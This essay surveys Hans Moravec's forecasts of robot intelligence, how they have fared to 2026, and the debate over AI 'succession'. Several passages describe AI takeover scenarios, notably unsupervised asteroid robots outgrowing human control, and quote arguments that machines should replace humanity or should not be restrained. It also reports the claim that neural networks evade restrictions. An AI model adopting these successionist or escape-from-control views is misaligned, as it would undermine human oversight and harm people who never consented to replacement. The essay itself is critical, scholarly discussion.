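Much of this comes from *Mind Children*, but the examples are better. If someone asks a third-generation robot why there are candles on the table, the robot can consult its simulation of the house, its owner and itself, and reply that it put them there because its owner likes candlelit dinners and it likes to please its owner.

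The discussion in *Robot* of how people would live is largely new, and it partly answers Waldrop's complaint that *Mind Children* had little on employment. Moravec pointed out that schooling can now take up half a working lifetime. If machines did the work, people could return to something like the village life that suits their instincts. Companies would run without human employees or investors, and people would help write the laws governing these companies. On his web page for the book, Moravec compares this to a comfortable retirement paid for by "tame" superintelligences.

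Moravec expected this retirement to be temporary, though. He wrote that the future belongs to "wild" intelligences beyond our control, which will spread through space and turn it into thinking matter. He still called the machines our progeny and thought their arrival inevitable barring a cataclysm, and he advised people "to bow out when we can no longer contribute".

Reviewers of *Robot* tended to trust the robotics more than the rest. The lawyer Greg Burch (1998), in *Moravec's "Robot"*, found the same basic ideas as in *Mind Children* in more detail, and had misgivings about the speculative last third. Robert Killheffer (1999), in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction*, thought Moravec's long experience of building robots made his predictions easier to accept. Killheffer had championed AI for as long as he could remember, but was surprised to find himself resisting the idea that machines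 should replace humans. He asked why people would ever choose such a future, and suggested that they might not build the robots.

Jim Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, was more sceptical about the timetable. He thought slow hardware might be a temporary problem, but software was a harder one because programs had no common sense. He also saw no profit in a robot that could do everything a person can, joking that unskilled labour already produces people cheaply. Moravec had made nearly the same joke, and because of that concern about cost, he tied his forecasts to when a computer as powerful as a human brain would cost $1,000.

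Holt's best objection was about consciousness. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued that a waterfall's changing states can be interpreted as a computer running any program. If running the right program is enough for a mind, then waterfalls have minds. Moravec accepted this conclusion in *Robot*, even for rocks, though by his 1976 measure a rock computes almost nothing. Holt wondered why anyone should work to turn the universe into mind if it is mind already.

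### What limits progress

Moravec published the core of the new estimate before *Robot* came out, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), where he also checked it against chess. He rated Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the agreement is weak support for the estimate.

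In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether computing power was what held AI back. Moravec's examples of progress keeping pace with hardware were chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Hanson replied that many researchers had avoided those fields because they needed so much computing, and had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, where faster machines might not help. He also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and spend the savings on supercomputers for the rest.

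Moravec answered that McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that more computing power was unnecessary, and that AI had never had the money for it. Cheap special-purpose machines had been a disappointment. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. He partly agreed about knowledge, since he thought most of our intelligence is unconscious and needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge".

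When Hanson pressed him, Moravec built a simple model. It assumed that a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year, as does each researcher's 100-MIPS computer. The price of computing halves every year and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, so the researchers succeed in year 20. If the laboratories fire half the researchers and double everyone else's computing, the hardware is ready in year 19. If they keep only ten researchers, it is ready in year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He compared making discoveries to winning a lottery, which depends on having enough tickets.

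This is a large concession, because if progress takes trial and error as well as fast machines, a price chart alone can't predict when it will come. Hanson noted that the model still lacked any account of how many trials AI would need or how quickly researchers could make them.

Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, doubted that the retina was a good basis for estimating the brain's computing power, because it is flat, regular and highly optimised, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. He preferred to scale up from the retina by neuron count rather than volume, and concluded that Moravec's 100 million MIPS might be ten or a hundred times too small. This seems to be a mistake, because his figures give the brain 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which implies 1 to 10 million MIPS and makes Moravec's number too large.

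Sandberg's other method gives an estimate a hundred times Moravec's. He divided the cortex into about 10⁸ columns of roughly a hundred neurons each. If each column connects to one per cent of the others, there are 10¹⁴ links. If each link carries a hundred pulses per second and each pulse takes one instruction, the brain needs 10¹⁶ instructions per second, or 10¹⁰ MIPS.

Moravec replied that counting pulses measures "the fuss" of computing and not the result, although he had made his own first estimate, in the early 1970s, by counting switching operations. He defended using volume as the measure, arguing that evolution could build two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, and would get the most computing it could from the space. He admitted that the retina might be more or less efficient than the rest of the brain. The estimates in this exchange run from a million MIPS to ten billion,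 but with computing power doubling every year, that range changes the forecast by only about thirteen years. Uncertainty about the brain's computing power therefore affects the forecast less than uncertainty about what else AI needs.

### 2010, 2028 or 2040

People still disagree about when *Mind Children* says human-level machines will arrive. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, presents an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec announces in 1988 that they will come around 2010. Several readers objected that Yudkowsky was attributing to Moravec a claim he hadn't made, and pointed to the heading "Human equivalence in 40 years", which implies 2028. The journalist Lucas Handley, in *La sorprendente predicción de Hans Moravec sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026), also gives 2028, as the year when computers would match the brain's processing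 power.

Much of the confusion comes from the term "human equivalence", which Penrose had already disliked. In the book, Moravec expects a supercomputer to have a brain's computing power in 2010 and a personal computer to have it in 2030. The forty years in the heading matches the date for the personal computer. His description of what robots will be able to do is set about half a century ahead, around 2038. He expects these robots to reason astonishingly better than a person and to see and move about as well as one.

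Yudkowsky's date also depends on somebody using the first big enough supercomputer to build an artificial person. Moravec had counted on something like that in the 1970s, when he imagined an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme. He recalled in 2004 that by the mid-1980s even an AI supercomputer had seemed unlikely. In the 1998 paper he asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one "ersatz-human" when there were millions of cheap originals. The paper came ten years after *Mind Children*, but its argument fits the book's text better than Yudkowsky's reading does.

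Yudkowsky's main argument, which doesn't rely on the date, is that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind needs at that level of knowledge. Moravec could chart only the available computing. Good designers might even need fewer operations than a brain uses, because electronics performs sequential steps so much faster than neurons do. Hanson had raised a similar difficulty in 1998, and Moravec never really resolved it.

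### The record to December 2026

The hardware arrived earlier than forecast. By 2004, Moravec noted, Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations per second. Yudkowsky dates this milestone to 2008, which is too late. Personal computers reached the same speed about ten years ahead of schedule. Sony's PlayStation 5 went on sale for $499 in November 2020, and the company rates its graphics chip at 10.3 trillion operations per second. *Robot*'s higher mark of 100 trillion has nearly been met. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090 graphics card at about 105 trillion, but the card alone had a list price of $1,999 in January 2025.

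These are peak ratings for graphics chips, which reach them only when thousands of small processors work at once. Moravec's MIPS came from tests of ordinary programs, so the comparison favours the new machines. After the Connection Machine, he had little faith in highly parallel hardware. In the 1998 exchange, the engineer Dan Clemmensen argued that cheap specialised chips might bring human-level hardware sooner. Moravec mentioned graphics chips as an example, but replied that the advantage of specialised chips might be "fleeting". Graphics chips turned out to suit neural networks extremely well, and much of today's AI runs on their descendants.

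The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the price forecast "remarkably accurate", and as a forecast of computing power it was. But no games console had human-level intelligence in 2020. Gwern also asks whether Moravec would now replace the retina comparison with an estimate of the computing needed to train a system. Moravec had estimated only the computing needed to run a mind. He suggested in 1998 that factories might train robots on computers a thousand times more powerful than the ones inside them, but his dates did not account for that training.

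Machines have gone well beyond most people in abstract reasoning. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct. Moravec had expected superhuman reasoning to come last, in robots that could already see, move and learn. Instead it came from systems without bodies that learned mostly from text.

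Moravec had also dismissed neural nets, which he listed in *The Universal Robot* among the fads of the 1980s, alongside expert systems and fuzzy logic. Geoffrey Hinton was developing neural nets on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon, and according to 虎嗅网, Moravec now admits that he didn't take them seriously. He was right that enough computing power would matter more than most of his colleagues believed, but he wrongly expected programmers to write a robot's abilities module by module instead of using that power to train neural nets.

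Household robots are far behind Moravec's timetable. In 1999 he predicted that by 2010 machines as big as people would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Robot vacuum cleaners did arrive, and they map a home and return to a dock much as he described, but the one he now owns is the first to meet the hopes he had in the 1980s. In *Robots are questions as well as answers*, Geoff Mulgan (2026) counts more than four million robots in industry and describes others that sprint and dance, but he owns none and suspects that his readers don't either. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine general-purpose robots making beds and carrying coffee in a care home in 2036.

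Perception has improved much more than household robots have, but it remains a weak point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. This is roughly what Moravec's paradox would predict, although the exam consists of questions that some model had already failed, and it doesn't test movement.

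Moravec wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that he would be proved wrong if some animal or human skill still eluded robots once they had enough computing power to match a whole brain. Brains would then have to have an ability that computers lack. Robots' difficulty with folding laundry does not yet show this, because cheap computers have only just come near his figure of 100 trillion operations per second and researchers have had little time to use them in robots. His dates for human ability, 2038 in *Mind Children* and 2040 in *Robot*, are also more than ten years away. Moravec seems untroubled by the delays. In 虎嗅网's account of the 2026 interview he says that things are broadly on track, and in Handley's that they are moving faster than he expected.

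## The book's standing among transhumanists and writers on AI risk

Moravec's most enthusiastic readers were transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. In the early 1990s the most active group, the extropians, had a magazine called *Extropy*, an institute led by the philosopher Max More, and a busy email list. According to 虎嗅网, Yudkowsky, Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used early lists like this one to discuss questions Moravec had raised, such as whether machines could improve themselves and how quickly. Moravec also had considerable influence on Ray Kurzweil's well-known graphs of accelerating technology.

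Moravec also wrote for transhumanists. His list of publications includes two articles in *Extropy*, "Time Travel and Computing" (July 1992) and "Pigs in Cyberspace" (January 1993). Max More invited his paper for the Extropy Institute's first conference in 1994, and Bostrom invited his 1998 paper on computer hardware for the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

Mind transfer appealed to people who hoped to see the postbiological world for themselves, but in "Pigs in Cyberspace" Moravec doubted that it would keep them human for long. He thought people need the sense of having a body, so a transferred mind would need a simulated body and simulated surroundings. Simulating these would take computing power that the machines around it use for thinking. He compared such a person to someone in a diving suit plodding among dolphins. To compete, the person would drop the simulated body,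 then the parts of the mind that dealt with it, and then replace whatever else was slow, leaving a mind that might think wonderfully but would hardly be human.

In the meantime he expected people to stay in charge. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) called the first useful robots "literal-minded slaves". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) explained how to keep even superhuman machines in that position. Very powerful modules would do a robot company's planning, while much simpler ones decided which outcomes it wanted. People would write the law into the simple modules, perhaps all of corporate law, with weightings to settle conflicts. Companies built this way would not want to cheat, though they might interpret the rules creatively until somebody tuned them. "Police" clauses would make them act together against any company that went wrong, and only humans would vote. Moravec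 had few qualms about this "disenfranchised bondage", since a robot can be built to enjoy it, but he didn't explain how that fits with regarding the robots as our children.

Members of the extropian list measured their own forecasts against Moravec's. When the writer Damien Broderick remarked in August 2000 that Moravec seemed to be pushing his forecast back a decade at a time, Yudkowsky answered that he had moved his own from 2030 to 2020 to 2010, "so it all balances out". The next year, Molloy (2001), in *Robots Rising*, reported an interview in which Moravec advised people who still doubted him to wait and see. Moravec promised another book for 2008 but never published it.

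### The end of humanity, as Moravec told it in 1995

The fullest account of how Moravec thought humanity would end is "Superhumanism" (1995), an interview in *Wired* by the science fiction writer Charles Platt. In the scenario Moravec describes, robot companies have moved factories and dangerous research to the asteroids, where there is plenty of material and nobody regulates safety. A small colony of robots can build everything else it needs there, including copies of itself. People control the companies on Earth, which control the colonies. The trouble starts when one company goes bankrupt, leaving its research division in space with no supervision.

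The abandoned robots keep their drive to compete and start to evolve. They turn the local matter into machines and use all the sunlight they can get. Moravec expected few wars, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Intelligence gives them a greater advantage, so the robots make themselves smaller and pack more thought into less matter, and the region they occupy grows towards Earth. He did not think humanity would last long after that. The takeover would be "swift and painless", because the machines would be so far beyond us that we would not know what had happened.

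The laws of 1994 offer little protection here. Moravec had suggested extending the police clauses to defend the whole planet, but obedient machines on Earth would then have to hold off wild ones that were improving faster. Platt objected that, even for companies on Earth, the police clauses were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first. Moravec agreed that the arrangement was unstable, and said that writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. Much of what researchers now call AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems want what their makers intend, is an attempt to do that work.

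Moravec denied that this amounted to extinction. He called the robots "a continuation of us" and said they would no more end humanity than children end their parents' generation. But children don't usually cause their parents' deaths, and the people alive during the takeover he predicted would otherwise have gone on living. He also expected the machines to be curious about their origins and to re-create us in many simulations, and he concluded that we are probably already in one. Bostrom published a more careful argument of the same kind eight years later. If pattern identity is wrong, though, the simulated people are only copies of the dead.

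Moravec's account of choice is confused, because people who never buy a robot would still be subject to the takeover. He told Platt that he only wanted to give people options: they could buy a cleaning robot or not, then upgrade to one that learns, then to one that claims to be conscious and loves them. Yet he had also said that progress "is inflicted on people", and that people like himself were mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. When Platt asked about people who disliked this progress, Moravec said they would get used to it.

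### Forecast, warning or opposing view

Writers who worry about advanced AI have often accepted Moravec's forecast without sharing his pleasure in it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge cited *Mind Children* for the steady growth of computer hardware, and largely because of that trend he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He counted human extinction among the possible results. He still told Platt that Moravec was beyond the wildest extremes of the other technological optimists, and added that he meant this as praise.

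The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on the risks of AI, borrowed a picture from Moravec's 1998 paper for his book *Life 3.0* (2017). It shows human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills and social interaction among the peaks, while a flood of computing power rises. In one of the futures Tegmark describes, which is close to that of *Mind Children*, people accept machines as their descendants and make a graceful exit. However, Tegmark thinks a universe of machines with no experiences would be a terrible waste.

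Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took Moravec's work as a warning. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, 2000) quotes a passage from *Robot* about how northern mammals displaced almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge joining the Americas. Moravec wrote that in a completely free market, superior robots would affect humans in the same way. Joy concluded that people should give up research on the most dangerous technologies, a step Moravec thought impossible. Writers now often use Moravec's phrases as warnings and leave out his reasons for optimism. Improve the News' *Hans Moravec* lists only one claim under his name, that humanity will not last long once there is AI in space. The columnist Maureen Dowd, whom Tony quotes, used "mind children" for AI that is still a toddler and will one day keep us as pets.

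Others think the book's view should be opposed. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, said the book was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, Platt reports. Moravec told an interviewer in 2026 that Weizenbaum, in a debate in Germany, accused him of proposing what amounted to the genocide of biological humans, and that most of the audience agreed. Moravec remembered thinking that no species lasts for ever, according to 虎嗅网. That is true, but it doesn't answer the charge, because the fact that people die doesn't justify killing them. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, opens by quoting the book on a human race "swept away by a tide of cultural change", and its subtitle calls this a project to make human beings extinct. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) names Moravec and Kurzweil as early exponents of the dream of using technology to free the mind from its material.

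An undated review in Mediamatic dismissed *Mind Children* as "a giddy assortment of near crackpot ideas" and Moravec as "basically religious". It also disputed the claim that succession can't be stopped. Americans had the means to build cities in space in the 1970s, it argued, but didn't because nobody needed them enough to pay, and the same could happen with thinking machines. This doubt was reasonable in the 1990s, but chatbots have since found paying customers much faster than household robots have.

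### Whether a mind can leave its body

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles opened *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) by recalling that Moravec's robot surgeon struck her as a nightmare. She wondered how anyone could believe that a mind would stay the same in an entirely different medium. Penrose had doubted that a computer could be conscious at all, but Hayles's objection applies even if it can.

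Hayles traced Moravec's confidence to the information theory of the 1940s. Engineers needed to measure how much a telephone line could carry, so they defined information in a way that ignored both what a message meant and what it was made of. The definition worked very well for telephones, but people then began to speak of information as a separate thing that could pass from one material to another without loss. Moravec treats people this way when he compares a person to a sentence printed in many books. But a pattern always exists in some material, and Hayles argued that the material helps make the pattern what it is. Hunger, tiredness and fear come from having a particular kind of body, and they shape what people notice and want. A program that copied only the brain would lack the body that gave rise to much of what it copied.

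A defender could reply that the surgeon need only simulate the body too. If a simulated stomach sends the same signals as a real one, the mind should carry on as before. This is a good reply, and it turns part of Hayles's objection into a question about how much of the body matters. But Moravec had already explained in "Pigs in Cyberspace" why people wouldn't keep the simulated body. Even if someone wakes from the operation as the same person, the competition Moravec describes would gradually take away what made them that person. Joy also doubted that the machines themselves would be our children in any sense.

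### What competition would select

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), six years after inviting Moravec's hardware paper, Bostrom examined where this kind of competition might lead. He pointed out that minds in computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so the kinds that earned the most for what they cost to run would soon outnumber the rest. Play, humour, art and love were presumably worth the time and energy for our ancestors, for instance because they attracted mates and allies. Nothing guarantees that they would be worth it in an economy of programs, so minds that worked all the time could displace minds that enjoyed themselves.

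Minds might go further and buy standard modules that do arithmetic, planning or conversation better than their own equipment does. Each purchase would make a mind more competitive, and minds that refused would fall behind. In the end there might be only modules trading services with one another, none of them complicated in the way that produces consciousness. This civilisation could still make discoveries and spread through space, but nobody would be there to benefit. Bostrom thought that only very large-scale coordination could prevent such outcomes, perhaps through a single authority able to limit competition everywhere.

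Moravec had described much the same process and liked it. He told Platt that in the machines' expanding region "almost everything that happens is meaningful", because competition would eliminate anything idle. But he seems to mean that nearly all the matter there would be doing useful computation. A computation can be useful to a competitor without being worth anything to whoever performs it. His best defence would be strong AI, which implies that selection for intelligence should also preserve consciousness. That would rule out Bostrom's empty civilisation, but not one whose workers are conscious and never enjoy anything.

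The objection is awkward for Moravec because he relied on competition to show that succession would happen. Fiercer competition strengthens that claim but leaves the heirs less free to keep anything of ours that doesn't help them compete.

### Should AI succeed us?

People who want AI to take over from humanity are now called successionists. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, the journalist Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium on building a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised the event. Moravec had used the same phrase in the abstract of *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, where he wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something new, depending on one's point of view.

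Faggella thinks a machine, however powerful, would deserve to replace us only if it were conscious and could keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value. Moravec required neither, and counted intelligent machines as our heirs because they came from our culture. Faggella's conditions largely answer Bostrom's worry and Waldrop's complaint about consciousness. But someone would have to check that a machine met them before handing over to it, and there is still no accepted test for consciousness. The machine would also have to keep meeting them afterwards, whatever competition it faced.

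Another difference concerns the machines' freedom. Larry Page, a founder of Google, held that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a digest of a press article from October 2025. According to the same article, Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on machine learning, compares AIs to children and asks why they shouldn't be powerful if they become smarter than people. Sutton quoted Moravec in a 2023 talk on AI succession, including the advice to bow out. But in 1994 Moravec was content to keep superior machines in bondage for as long as it lasted, and Page's position fits better with calling the machines our children.

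Hanson has probably made the best case for taking the comparison with children seriously. He argues that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future in general. Given enough time, our biological descendants would also outdo us and hold values we find strange. Few people think this gives us the right to stop them, so we need a reason to count descent through minds for less than descent through genes. Moravec also argued that a purely biological humanity will sooner or later meet a disaster it can't survive, such as a large comet. If so, machines might be the only way for anything we value to last.

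These arguments are strongest over very long periods and much weaker as a reason to build successors within the lifetimes of people who haven't agreed to it. A slow change over thousands of years would also leave each generation free to raise the next. At Faggella's symposium, the former congressman Brad Carson said that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing, and Vox calls for a new humanism to oppose the successionists. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a large AI laboratory who didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other outcome. Teslo objects that even such optimistic futures leave people little room to decide anything for themselves. The attitude she describes resembles Moravec's belief that nobody can stop the transition to machine successors, but without his enthusiasm.

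Succession might happen whoever wins this argument. One contribution to the LessWrong debate *Alignment and succession* points out that people could lose power gradually without anybody violating their property rights. AI researchers build powerful systems to pursue their own goals, and the systems then pursue goals of their own. Moravec's customers, who upgrade their cleaning robots one model at a time, would lose power the same way. This is a serious argument that succession could happen without anyone deciding on it, but it gives no reason to want it.

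The philosopher Émile P. Torres thinks the word "successionism" hides a larger group. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) separates people who want autonomous machines to displace us from people who want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres expects ordinary humans to die out in both cases, because posthumans would have no use for them and would want their resources. Moravec belongs in both groups, since he expected autonomous machines to take over and proposed mind transfer for anyone who wanted to join them. The hope of becoming posthuman is still alive in Silicon Valley. The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) begins with a dinner party whose host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically.

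Moravec no longer wants to be uploaded, which he told his 2026 interviewer sounded uncomfortable and a little painful. He has also given up an assumption behind much of his optimism. 虎嗅网 reports that when he wrote about parents and children, he believed people would program every nuance of the machines' motives. He now thinks such control won't work very well, because neural networks already get around restrictions. He still says we will have to make way for the machines. In 1995 he could argue that they would keep many of our values because we would have put them there, and he has not offered another reason to expect this.
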